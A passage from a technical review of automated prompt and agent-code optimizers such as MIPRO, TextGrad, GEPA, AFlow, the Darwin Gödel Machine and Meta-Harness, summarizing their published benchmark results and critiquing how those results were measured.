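3. Pick one instruction and one demonstration set per module, and score the program on a small random batch of training examples.
4. Update a statistical model that predicts which combinations score well, use it to pick the next combination, and repeat.
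5. At intervals, score the combination with the best average on the full training set. Return the best of those.

If the agent has ten instructions and ten demonstration sets for each of its two modules, there are 10,000 combinations. The statistical model makes this manageable because it learns from each trial about every option used in it. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues point out that the drawback is a fixed set of options. If none of the ten instructions tells the model to name Spielberg, recombining them won't produce one that does.

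"Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs" tests MIPRO on seven tasks. Llama-3-8B runs the programs, and GPT-3.5 writes the instructions in most experiments. The scores are test-set averages over five runs.

| Task | Seed | Instructions only | Demonstrations only | Both (MIPRO) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotPotQA | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HotPotQA with special answer formats | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
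| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| ScoNe (logic with nested negation) | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| Iris (classifying flowers) | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Iris with a misspelled prompt | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
| Heart disease (yes or no) | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

Demonstrations improved scores more than instructions did on every task but one. The exception was the version of HotPotQA in which the required answer format depends on whether the answer is a person, a date or a place. An instruction can state all of these rules, which a few examples can't cover. Some of the largest gains probably came from repairing a very poor seed. The seed for heart disease scored 26.8% on a yes-or-no question, well below chance. On the correctly spelled Iris task, MIPRO had the higher training score (98.4 against 95.2) but the lower test score, which suggests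 that it overfitted.

### Criticism passed backwards

TextGrad deals with credit assignment by imitating the way neural networks learn. Training a network involves working backwards from the error to calculate how each weight contributed to it. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, replace these numbers with written criticism. For the failed *Jaws* run it would go roughly like this:

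1. A model reads the agent's answer and its evaluation, and criticizes the answer: it does not give Spielberg's birthplace.
2. A model reads the second query together with this criticism, and criticizes the query: it should have asked about Steven Spielberg.
3. A model reads `QUERY_PROMPT` together with the criticism of the query, and criticizes the prompt: it doesn't mention using names from earlier passages.
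4. A model rewrites `QUERY_PROMPT` to take the criticism into account.

For each update, TextGrad makes at most one extra model call per connection in the program. When a batch contains several questions, it combines the criticisms of the prompt from all of them before rewriting the prompt. In the prompt experiments, it keeps the new version only if the validation score rises.

Those experiments used one prompt and one answer, so they don't show how useful criticism remains after passing through a longer pipeline. GPT-3.5 did the tasks, and GPT-4o wrote the feedback. Over 12 updates with three questions each, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% at counting objects, from 76.7% to 79.8% at sorting words, and from 72.9% to 81.1% on GSM8K. DSPy's bootstrapping with eight demonstrations reached 84.9%, 79.8% and 81.1%. TextGrad therefore did better at counting objects, where the test set had only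 100 questions, and tied on the other two tasks. On GSM8K, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also added DSPy's demonstrations to TextGrad's prompt and got 82.1%, so the benefits of the two largely overlapped there.

### GEPA's reflection and Pareto selection

GEPA combines TextGrad's use of written feedback with a population of competing prompts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, divide the training data into questions for learning and questions for selection. One round has five steps:

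1. Choose a candidate, meaning a full set of prompts for the program, from those found so far.
2. Choose one module, taking the modules in turn.
3. Run the candidate on a small batch of learning questions. Record the module's inputs, outputs and reasoning, the score, and any text that the evaluation produces, such as an error message.
4. Have a model read all this and write a new prompt for the module.
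5. Run the new version on the same batch. If it scores higher than before, score it on all the selection questions and add it to the pool.

In the *Jaws* case, the evaluation might report that the answer was wrong and that the agent never retrieved the article on Spielberg. Reading this next to the two queries, the model could make the following change to `QUERY_PROMPT`:

```
Before:  Write a search query that helps answer the question.

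After:   Write a search query for a fact that the passages lack.
         If they name the person, place or work that the question
         only describes, search for that name.
         Do not repeat an earlier query.
```

GEPA tests the new prompt on the selection questions only if the agent answers more of the batch's three questions correctly than it did before the change, such as two instead of one. Otherwise, GEPA drops the prompt.

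A real run on HotPotQA produced a much longer prompt of the same kind. The seed prompt only instructed GPT-4.1 Mini to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first passages. The optimized prompt explains that the first search used the original question, that its results often cover only one of the things involved, and that the new query should target the missing information. It also warns against paraphrasing the question. In one of its examples, the summary is about a small civil parish, but the question concerns the population of the whole Madeira archipelago. GEPA could not change the program's first query, so the optimized prompt describes that query and explains how to compensate for it.

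The choice in step 1 affects the results a great deal. Suppose the pool holds three candidates and there are four selection questions:

| Candidate | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | right | right | right | wrong |
| B | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| C | right | right | wrong | wrong |

GEPA removes C because A does at least as well on every question and better on one. The remaining candidates form the Pareto frontier. GEPA picks one of them at random to build on, with probability proportional to the number of questions on which it has the top score, so it picks A three times in four and B once in four. An optimizer that always builds on the candidate with the best average score would never return to B, the only candidate that can answer question 4.

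Agrawal and colleagues compared three ways for GEPA to choose which prompt to build on, using Qwen3 8B on four tasks and keeping the rest of GEPA the same. Building on the best candidate raised the average score by 6.1 points, beam search, which keeps the top four, raised it by 5.1, and Pareto selection raised it by 12.4. All three versions could write the same prompts, so the choice of which prompt to build on accounted for about half of the gain from Pareto selection.

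### GEPA on six tasks

The main comparison in *GEPA* includes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts the model's weights to make answers with above-average scores more likely. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts per task, where a rollout is one run of the agent and the scoring of its answer. Agrawal and colleagues used MIPROv2, a version of MIPRO, as their main baseline. All figures are for Qwen3 8B.

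| Task | Seed | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotPotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
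| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat MIPROv2 on all six tasks and GRPO on five. Its lead over GRPO averaged six points, mostly from the two retrieval tasks, HotPotQA and HoVer. On LiveBench-Math, GEPA led by less than a point, and on AIME-2025, GRPO led by six. AIME-2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points.

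Agrawal and colleagues say that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. That figure is based on the 678 rollouts GEPA had used on IFBench when it found its best prompt. By total budget, the ratio ranges from about 3 on HoVer to 13 on the maths tasks. GEPA used most of its rollouts to score candidate prompts on the selection questions, and learned from only 79 to 737 rollouts. Reinforcement learning may also do better with more rollouts, since Agrawal and colleagues cite recent work that used hundreds of thousands. Their results are good evidence that prompt search works better with a few thousand rollouts, but don't show which method is better when rollouts are unlimited.

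With GPT-4.1 Mini, whose weights could not be trained, GEPA raised the six-task average from 53.0 to 65.2. TextGrad reached 59.1, MIPROv2 58.7 and OptoPrime, the Trace library's optimizer, 56.3. Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, using Qwen itself for reflection, scored 62.0 when GPT-4.1 Mini used them unchanged. This was higher than any of the three rival optimizers scored when tuning prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini directly, which means that much of the prompts' content was about the tasks rather than specific to one model. GEPA+Merge, a variant that combines the best modules of two candidates, scored one point higher than GEPA with GPT-4.1 Mini but two and a half points lower with Qwen.

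GEPA writes only instructions, and its success reverses the finding of Opsahl-Ong and colleagues that demonstrations matter more. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this mainly to newer models, which are better at following instructions and analysing their own mistakes. Their results show that the optimizer matters too. On HotPotQA with GPT-4.1 Mini, MIPROv2 limited to instructions scored 38.0, the same as the seed prompt, while GEPA's instructions scored 69.0 with the same model. MIPROv2 reached 58.0 when it could also use demonstrations.

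Newer models are still sensitive to irrelevant wording. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find additions to a prompt that would lower the score without changing the task. One resulting prompt, which contained stray remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, lowered GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. In most of its replies, the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of replacing it with a number.

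### A coding agent in place of the fixed loop

GEPA follows fixed rules for picking candidates, deciding when to run a validation and choosing which prompt to return. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves these decisions to a coding agent called ReASearch. The agent has tools to draw a batch of training questions, run a prompt on any questions it chooses, and validate a prompt, though validation returns only the overall accuracy. It can also write Python to analyse the results, and it keeps a file of lessons. At the end it reviews the whole history and chooses a final prompt, which need not be the one with the highest validation score and may be entirely new.

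Li and colleagues compared ReASearch and GEPA on improving a system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the prompts for both, and both made the same number of calls to the target agent's model. Both methods searched the same edit space, so the experiment compares how they search. The scores are averages of three runs.

| Task | Model in the target agent | Seed | GEPA | ReASearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
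| AIME 2025 | GPT-4.1 Mini | 46.0 | 50.7 | 52.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 82.1 | 83.4 |
| HotPotQA | GPT-4.1 Mini | 63.0 | 65.8 | 67.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (software tasks in a terminal) | GPT-5 | 35.6 | 42.2 | 53.3 |

ReASearch led by one or two points on three of the tasks and by eleven on Terminal-Bench. Li and colleagues found in its logs that it rechecked promising prompts on more training questions before running a validation, and returned to an earlier prompt when a series of changes had failed. Both practices reduce the selection error that noisy scores cause. Careful reading of each failure should also help most on Terminal-Bench, where runs are long and informative and data is scarce. But that is the only benchmark with a large lead. The matched budget also covers only calls to the target agent's model, so ReASearch could use Claude more heavily for each of those calls.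 Li and colleagues report that a full run costs under $20, comparable to the published cost of GEPA.

Their table also shows how much an optimizer's gain depends on its starting point. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's HotPotQA score from 38.0 to 69.0, a gain of 31 points. Li and colleagues report a gain of 2.8 points for the same optimizer, model and benchmark, even with a stronger model writing the prompts. Their agent started at 63.0, so it already had most of the improvement GEPA made in the earlier experiment. The 31-point gain therefore reflects the poor seed at least as much as the optimizer.

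### Prompt gains under different topologies

The seed also includes the program, and *MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) measured how gains from prompt optimization vary with it. The study ran nine benchmarks in reasoning, coding and tool use, each with a single agent and with four team layouts. In the independent layout, agents work in parallel and vote. In the sequential layout, each agent passes its output to the next. In the centralized layout, a coordinator hands out subtasks and combines the results. In the decentralized layout, agents exchange messages once and then choose an answer together. An extension of GEPA tuned the agents' prompts one after another while the layout stayed fixed.

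| Topology | Average before | Average after | Change | Change on MATH | Change on HotPotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 49.9 | 54.1 | +4.2 | +2 | +13 |
| Independent | 58.3 | 57.8 | −0.5 | −16 | −1 |
| Sequential | 58.4 | 58.9 | +0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Centralized | 56.2 | 57.8 | +1.6 | +3 | −9 |
| Decentralized | 59.0 | 61.3 | +2.3 | 0 | +12 |

Prompt optimization helped the single agent most, partly because the teams started higher and had less room to improve. The single agent's normalized gain was still the largest, at 0.08, compared with 0.06 for the decentralized team and less for the others.

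The worst result was on MATH, a set of competition problems, where independent agents fell from 76% to 60%. Bai and Shi suggest that changes to the prompts of agents that don't communicate may cancel each other out. The loss reflects a failure of the search, either in the prompts it wrote or in the ones it chose, rather than a limit on what prompts can achieve in that layout. The seed prompts were in the edit space, so an optimizer that simply returned them would have lost nothing. Larger teams were harder to optimize. On HotPotQA and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the average change went from +2.4 points with two agents to −2.1 with ten.

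These figures are noisy. The scores move in steps of one to four points, which suggests test sets of roughly 25 to 100 tasks. At that size, an average over nine benchmarks could easily be off by two points, so the difference between +4.2 and +2.3 is uncertain. Repeated experiments also disagree. On HotPotQA, the centralized team lost nine points in the comparison of topologies but gained between one and ten in a separate comparison of three message formats, depending on the format.

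A larger gain from prompt optimization may only make up for a lower starting score. Bai and Shi found that optimization added 1.6 points when agents wrote to each other freely and 4.3 when they had to fill in a structured form, and concluded that structure gives optimization more room. But the structured teams started at 17.9, compared with 21.1 for the free-form teams, and after optimization they were still slightly behind, at 22.1 to 22.8. With an extension of MIPRO as the optimizer, the structured teams did finish ahead, at 24.1 to 21.3.

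Every team in the study scored higher with its original prompts than the single agent did with optimized prompts. The weakest team scored 56.2, and the single agent scored 54.1. Changing the program improved scores more on average than tuning the text. This doesn't show that code search is better than prompt search, because Bai and Shi chose the layouts themselves instead of having an optimizer find them. A team also makes more model calls than a single agent, and the single agent might gain as much by using the extra calls to answer several times.

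The other results in favour of prompt search also don't show whether it works better than code search, because none of these studies compared an optimizer that can edit only prompts with one that can also edit the surrounding program. GEPA's largest gains, for example, were on HotPotQA and HoVer, where it started from a program that a person had already designed to search in several steps.

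## Systems that write agent code: methods and published results

Systems that write agent code differ mainly in how much of the program people write in advance and how much information about earlier attempts the optimizer can access.

### Meta Agent Search

Hu and colleagues coined the name ADAS for a whole research area, but later papers use it for their algorithm, Meta Agent Search. In this algorithm a meta-agent, GPT-4o in their experiments, writes one new agent after another. A framework of fewer than 100 lines handles the calls to the model and the format of its replies, so the meta-agent has to write only one Python function, `forward`, which receives a task and returns an answer. Self-Refine, a hand-designed agent in which the model criticizes its own answer and tries again, looks roughly like this in the framework:

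```
def forward(self, task):
    solver = Module(["reasoning", "answer"])
    critic = Module(["feedback", "correct"])
    notes = [task]
    reasoning, answer = solver(notes, "Think step by step, then solve.")
    for attempt in range(5):
        feedback, correct = critic([task, reasoning, answer],
                                   "Say where the answer may be wrong.")
        if correct == "True":
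            break
        notes += [reasoning, answer, feedback]
        reasoning, answer = solver(notes, "Use the feedback to try again.")
    return answer
```

The search keeps an archive of agents, which starts with hand-designed ones such as Self-Refine, self-consistency and a debate among several model calls. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The meta-agent reads the framework code, some examples of common coding mistakes, and the archive with its scores. The prompt asks it to draw lessons from the earlier agents and propose an "interestingly new" one, and encourages it to borrow from academic papers. It replies with its reasoning, a name and a `forward` function.
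2. It checks its own work twice. The first time, it compares the design with the archive, looks for bugs, and replaces the design if it is too similar to an earlier one. The second time, it goes through the code again with the list of common mistakes.
3. The framework runs the new agent on validation tasks. If the code crashes, the meta-agent reads the error message and repairs the code, up to five times.
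4. The agent joins the archive with its score, however low.

Because weak agents stay in the archive, the meta-agent can reuse an idea that didn't work well the first time. But like OPRO, it gets only overall scores, without logs of individual runs. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this wastes information and suggest letting the meta-agent analyse the logs.

### An agent for visual puzzles

On ARC, the set of visual puzzles, each question shows a few pairs of grids, and the agent has to write code for the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Hu and colleagues used small grids, with 20 puzzles for validation and 60 for testing, and GPT-3.5 as the model in the target agents. In the third iteration the meta-agent combined several independent attempts with refinement and a final vote, and later designs kept this pattern. The best agent works as follows:

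1. Write five programs independently, run each on the puzzle's example grids, and drop any that solve none of them.
2. For each remaining program, ask one model call to comment as a human reviewer would, and three more to comment as experts on efficiency, readability and simplicity.
3. Rewrite each program three times, using the comments and the results on the examples.
4. Take the three programs that solve the most examples, and have a last call write the final program from them.

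This agent scored 13.7% on the test puzzles, compared with 8.0% for self-consistency, the best hand-designed agent. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to its elaborate feedback. But the code printed in their paper splits the feedback comments into words, removes duplicates with a Python set, which doesn't preserve order, and joins the rest, so the model that rewrites the programs receives a jumble of words. The gain more likely came from making five attempts, rewriting each repeatedly and choosing among them by their results on the examples. This takes up to 41 model calls per puzzle, while self-consistency made five attempts.

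The score of 13.7% is probably also too high, because Hu and colleagues ran every discovered agent on the test puzzles and reported the three with the highest test accuracy. Their experiments with other models use the same puzzles but are more informative. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Agent | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
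| Best hand-designed agent for each model | 8.0 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
| Structured Feedback and Ensemble (described above) | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
| Hierarchical Committee Reinforcement | 13.3 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 39.7 |
| Dynamic Memory and Refinement | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |

The agent that did best with GPT-3.5 kept a clear lead only with GPT-4o. The third agent led with every model, by 14 points with GPT-4o and 9 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hu and colleagues say it uses simpler feedback and more refinement, and suggest that stronger models benefit more from that combination.

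### Gains on four benchmarks

Hu and colleagues also ran a 30-iteration search on each of four question-answering benchmarks, again with GPT-3.5 in the target agents. Their baselines included OPRO, so this is one of the earliest published comparisons between code search and prompt search.

| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | OPRO | Meta Agent Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP (reading comprehension, F1 score) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
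| MGSM (school maths in several languages) | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

The gains on DROP and MGSM are large. Those on MMLU and GPQA are two to four points and could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals extend about three points on either side of each score. Hu and colleagues think GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer the harder questions in these two sets, which no arrangement of calls to the same model can fix.

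Meta Agent Search beat OPRO on all four benchmarks, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of editing code. The two methods also search differently, and an agent from Meta Agent Search can call the model dozens of times per question, while OPRO only rewords an instruction and can't add calls. On MGSM, the hand-designed debate agent beat OPRO by eight points without any search, so extra calls may account for much of the difference.

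The agents found on MGSM also did well on other maths benchmarks. The best of them scored 69.5% on GSM8K, against 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent. On GSM-Hard, which has larger numbers, the scores were 31.2% and 18.0%. The lead was three or four points on two easier sets. But the GSM8K baselines look weak. A single call with step-by-step reasoning scored 34.9%, while Khattab and colleagues got 50.0% from a similar GPT-3.5 program without demonstrations.

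Outside maths, the best agent from the MGSM search scored 71.9 on DROP, six points above the hand-designed agents but well below the 79.4 reached by searching on DROP itself. On GPQA, the MGSM agents scored slightly below the best hand-designed agent. Only some of what the search found was therefore useful beyond its own benchmark. Hu and colleagues also repeated the searches with an empty archive, and the resulting agents still beat every hand-designed one, so the method doesn't depend on good starting agents.

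### AFlow

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) argues that Meta Agent Search uses its experience inefficiently because it puts all its past designs into one growing list. AFlow's optimizer arranges its designs in a tree, where each node is a complete workflow and each branch is one change to a workflow.

A workflow consists of model calls joined by Python code. Every call has a model, a prompt, a temperature (which controls how random the output is) and an output format. AFlow fixes everything but the prompt, and searches over prompts and the code that joins the calls. It also supplies seven operators, ready-made pieces that the code can use: Generate, Format, Review and Revise, Ensemble (which combines several answers), Test, Programmer, and Custom, a single call with any prompt. The search starts from a nearly blank template and repeats four steps for up to 20 rounds:

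1. Select a workflow to build on, from the best ones so far and the blank template.
2. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet change it. The model reads the workflow, earlier changes to it and whether they helped, and a log of its answers next to the correct ones.
3. Run the new workflow five times on the validation questions and average the scores.
4. Record the result with the parent workflow, so that the next attempt to change it can take the result into account.

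The first step picks workflow *i*, with score *s*ᵢ, with probability

```
P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) × exp(α(s_i − s_max)) / Σ_j exp(α(s_j − s_max))
```

where *n* is the number of workflows to choose from, λ is 0.2 and α is 0.4. With scores in percentage points, three workflows that score 90, 88 and 80 would have chances of about 61%, 31% and 8%. The first term guarantees every candidate a minimum chance, including the blank template, so the search can always start afresh when a line of changes stops paying off.

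On GSM8K, the search added an operator in round 2 and another in round 3, and it improved a prompt in both round 8 and round 10. In round 5, Claude added a review step that changed finished answers without any reasoning, and in round 14, a step that rephrased the problem focused too much on the word "discount". Both steps lowered accuracy, and the search returned to earlier workflows.

Zhang and colleagues tested AFlow on six benchmarks, using GPT-4o mini to run the workflows. Self-consistency had the highest average score of the hand-designed methods. All scores are percentages.

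| Benchmark | One call | Self-consistency | ADAS, re-run | AFlow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotPotQA (F1) | 68.1 | 68.9 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (F1) | 68.3 | 78.8 | 76.6 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval (writing Python functions) | 87.0 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 94.7 |
| MBPP (short programming problems) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 53.4 | 83.4 |
| GSM8K | 92.7 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 93.5 |
| MATH (hardest level) | 48.6 | 50.4 | 35.4 | 56.2 |
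| Average | 72.8 | 76.0 | 67.2 | 80.3 |

*AFlow* reports an average improvement of 5.7% in its abstract, a relative figure that corresponds to a difference of 4.3 points. The largest gain was on MBPP, where the workflows that AFlow found write tests and run the code against them. Self-consistency has no such step, so part of the gain came from a testing tool that people had built in advance.

The ADAS scores are suspiciously low. They are almost six points below a single model call on average, and 18 points below it on MBPP. The original algorithm starts its archive with hand-designed agents, so a search that just returned the archive's best member should seldom do so badly. The 13-point lead over ADAS is therefore weak evidence that tree search is better than an archive. Other groups have since re-tested both systems against simple methods.

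### Operators, costs and the limits of AFlow's programs

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the predefined operators matter by removing them and repeating the search on GSM8K. The score fell only from 93.5% to 93.1%, and AFlow wrote its own version of an ensemble, which shows that the search can rediscover a simple design. But GSM8K is a poor benchmark for this experiment because a single call already scored 92.7%, which left less than a point for the operators to add. MBPP would have been a better test because AFlow gained ten points on it and it requires running code.

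AFlow falls between restricted and full code search. Its workflows join the calls with Python code, so they can contain loops and conditions, which are hard to express in a plain diagram of connected calls. The Custom operator accepts any prompt. But the search can't change the model or its settings, and each round typically adds one operator or edits one prompt, so most programs end up as short arrangements of the supplied operators. None of the seven operators looks up documents, so a developer would have to add one that does before using AFlow to build the two-retrieval agent.

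Zhang and colleagues also claim that AFlow lets smaller models outperform GPT-4o at 4.55% of its cost. Their cost analysis uses HumanEval, where GPT-4o mini with an AFlow workflow scored 94.7% and GPT-4o with a single call scored 93.9%. The test set has about 131 problems, so this is a lead of one problem. The smaller model is more accurately described as matching GPT-4o than outperforming it, though the saving is still useful.

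The 4.55% covers only the cost of running the finished workflow. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that one AFlow search costs about $44 with the recommended settings. A developer who uses the workflow thousands of times would soon recover that cost, provided the model stays the same. A workflow that AFlow found using DeepSeek-V2.5 scored only 90.8% on HumanEval when GPT-4o mini ran it, which is lower than the score for self-consistency.

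### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In Meta Agent Search and AFlow, the model that writes the agents stays the same throughout. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent rewrite its own program, so that a better agent might also be better at making the next improvement. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for language-model agents, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on coding tasks instead.

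The first agent has two tools, one to run shell commands and one to view and edit files. In each of 80 iterations, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. A model uses that agent's logs to propose a new feature, which the agent adds to a copy of its own code. The copy joins the archive if it can still edit code. The rules for picking agents and maintaining the archive are outside the program that the agent may edit.

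With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The search produced finer editing tools, such as one that replaces a single string instead of a whole file. It also changed the agent to make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose the best, which raises the cost of each task. A run of the search took about two weeks.

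A second search used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent scored almost the same on both sets, so the 50 tasks were not unusually easy. Most of the seven-point difference between the final scores is probably selection error from choosing the best of many agents on a small sample. The SWE-bench figure may be inflated too, since it comes from tasks that the search also used to select agents.

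Zhang and colleagues checked for this by testing each agent on the other benchmark. The agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that had evolved there. The agent from the Polyglot search brought a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. They also ran a version in which the first agent made all the changes, as a fixed meta-agent would. Scores improved at first but soon levelled off, which supports the idea that better coding agents make better changes to themselves. Another version, which always modified the latest agent instead of choosing one from an archive, also did worse than the full method.

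Later systems have extended the approach. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates agents by their lines of descent, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents make both the agent and the procedure for modifying it editable.

### Meta-Harness

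In Meta-Harness, Lee and colleagues use a coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, as the optimizer and give it nearly everything that earlier runs produced. A directory holds every earlier harness's source code, scores and traces, which record every prompt, reply, tool call and change to memory in each run.

One evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of such records, while Lee and colleagues estimate about 8,000 tokens for the largest experiments with GEPA. A model can't read 10 million tokens at once, so the coding agent searches the files with ordinary commands such as `grep`. In the most demanding experiment, the agent opened a median of 82 files per iteration. About 41% were source code and 40% were traces.

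The loop around the agent is simple:

1. The agent inspects any earlier code, scores and traces it chooses, and writes one or more new harnesses, each a single Python file.
2. A short test checks that each harness loads and runs.
3. A separate program scores the harnesses that pass on a search set, the tasks used for selection, and saves all the records in a new directory.

The agent chooses which earlier harness to build on, and can edit a few lines, combine two harnesses or start again. It receives written instructions on where the files are and what it may change, but diagnoses failures itself. Lee and colleagues found that improving these instructions affected the search more than changing the number of iterations or candidates did, so even an optimizer that writes code depends heavily on a prompt.

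### Text classification

In the first experiment, a model receives labelled examples one at a time, stores what it needs in memory, and then classifies new cases. The three datasets involve identifying the criminal charge in a legal case (215 possible answers), the disease behind a set of symptoms (22), and the chemicals needed to make a molecule (180). The model was GPT-OSS-120B, and the search tried 40 harnesses, starting from several hand-designed ones. The table shows test accuracy in percent and the number of tokens added to the prompt, in thousands.

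| Harness | Law | Symptoms | Chemistry | Average | Added tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No examples | 7.0 | 63.2 | 12.0 | 27.4 | 0 |
| All examples in the prompt | 29.0 | 78.3 | 15.0 | 40.8 | 12.3 |
| ACE | 29.0 | 77.8 | 16.0 | 40.9 | 50.8 |
| Meta-Harness | 45.0 | 86.8 | 14.0 | 48.6 | 11.4 |

ACE, the best hand-designed harness, has a model reflect on its experience and maintain a set of notes. Meta-Harness beat its accuracy by 7.7 points with less than a quarter of the added tokens. But putting all the examples in the prompt matched ACE's accuracy with about as many added tokens as Meta-Harness, so the token saving is due more to ACE's inefficiency than to Meta-Harness. About 70% of the accuracy gain came from the legal cases, and the new harness did slightly worse than ACE on chemistry.

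The winning harness builds a new prompt for each case. It lists every possible label, adds the most relevant earlier example of each, and places pairs of very similar examples with different labels side by side. For a theft case, the prompt might include a similar case that ended in a robbery charge, to show how the two charges differ. Prompt search could have produced the list of labels but not the rest, because a fixed prompt contains the same examples for every case.

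Lee and colleagues also tested the harness on nine datasets that the search had not used, with topics from bank queries to news. It averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE and 69.6% for a prompt with 32 examples. The harness's advantage therefore extends beyond the three original datasets, though it is smaller on the new ones.

### Olympiad problems

For the second experiment, Lee and colleagues gave the harness a library of more than 500,000 solved maths problems so it could retrieve examples to add to the prompt. They searched with 250 difficult problems and GPT-OSS-20B, and chose one harness from 109 candidates. The chosen harness sorts problems by keyword into combinatorics, geometry, number theory and everything else, and retrieves examples differently for each group. For combinatorics, it fetches 20 similar problems, removes near-duplicates and keeps three, with some preference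 for hard ones.

On 200 new problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, this harness raised average accuracy across five models from 34.1% with no retrieval to 38.8%, a gain of 4.7 points. Lee and colleagues call all five models held-out, but they had used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to select the harness. Without that model, the average gain is about 5.1 points, so the harness does transfer to new models.

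Most of the gain comes from having retrieval at all. BM25, a standard method that matches words, added 3.4 points, and the discovered harness itself uses BM25. Retrieving five examples by similarity of meaning added 4.0. The search improved on these simple methods by 0.7 to 1.3 points, which could easily be chance with 200 problems. But its benefit was more consistent, since retrieval by meaning lowered the scores of some models.

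### TerminalBench-2

TerminalBench-2 has 89 long tasks that an agent must complete by typing commands in a terminal. The search started from two published agents, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA. With Claude Opus 4.6, the harness it found completed 76.4% of the tasks, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA. The leading agent, ForgeCode, scored 81.8%, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score from its public code. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the new harness completed 37.6%, compared with 35.5% for the best of the other listed agents.

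Each of these leads amounts to about two tasks, and Lee and colleagues searched and scored on the same 89 tasks. They say that splitting such a small, expensive benchmark would have weakened the search, and that other teams also tune their agents on it. They checked the harnesses for task-specific text, both by hand and automatically. Such checks can catch memorized answers, but they can't remove the selection error that comes from picking the highest-scoring harness, so the result doesn't establish that the harness would beat Terminus-KIRA on new tasks.

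In one logged search, the coding agent's first two harnesses each fixed a plausible bug and also told the model to clean up after itself. Both scored about six points below the starting harness's 64.4%. The coding agent identified the cleanup instruction as common to both, inferred from the records that the model was deleting files it still needed, and tested a bug fix without the instruction. That version scored 63.3%.

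Three more attempts to change the agent's loop or instructions also failed. In the seventh iteration, the coding agent kept the existing program unchanged and added about 80 lines that run before the first model call. These lines add the working directory, installed languages, package managers and available memory to the prompt, which saves the model two to four turns of exploring its environment. This was the best harness of the run. The coding agent's logged reasoning is sensible, but a score on 90 attempts varies by about five points by chance, so some of the failures it explained may have been noise.

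### What the optimizer reads and what it may edit

Lee and colleagues compared Meta-Harness with other optimizers on the text classification task. Every method used Opus 4.6 to write proposals and evaluated the same number of harnesses. OpenEvolve has a model modify earlier programs. TTT-Discover has a rule for choosing which earlier proposal to build on, and only its text-optimization part was used. "Best of N" makes independent attempts to improve the seed. Lee and colleagues also ran Meta-Harness with less information. The figures are search-set accuracies for the median and best harnesses that each method proposed.

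| Method | Median | Best |
| --- | --- | --- |
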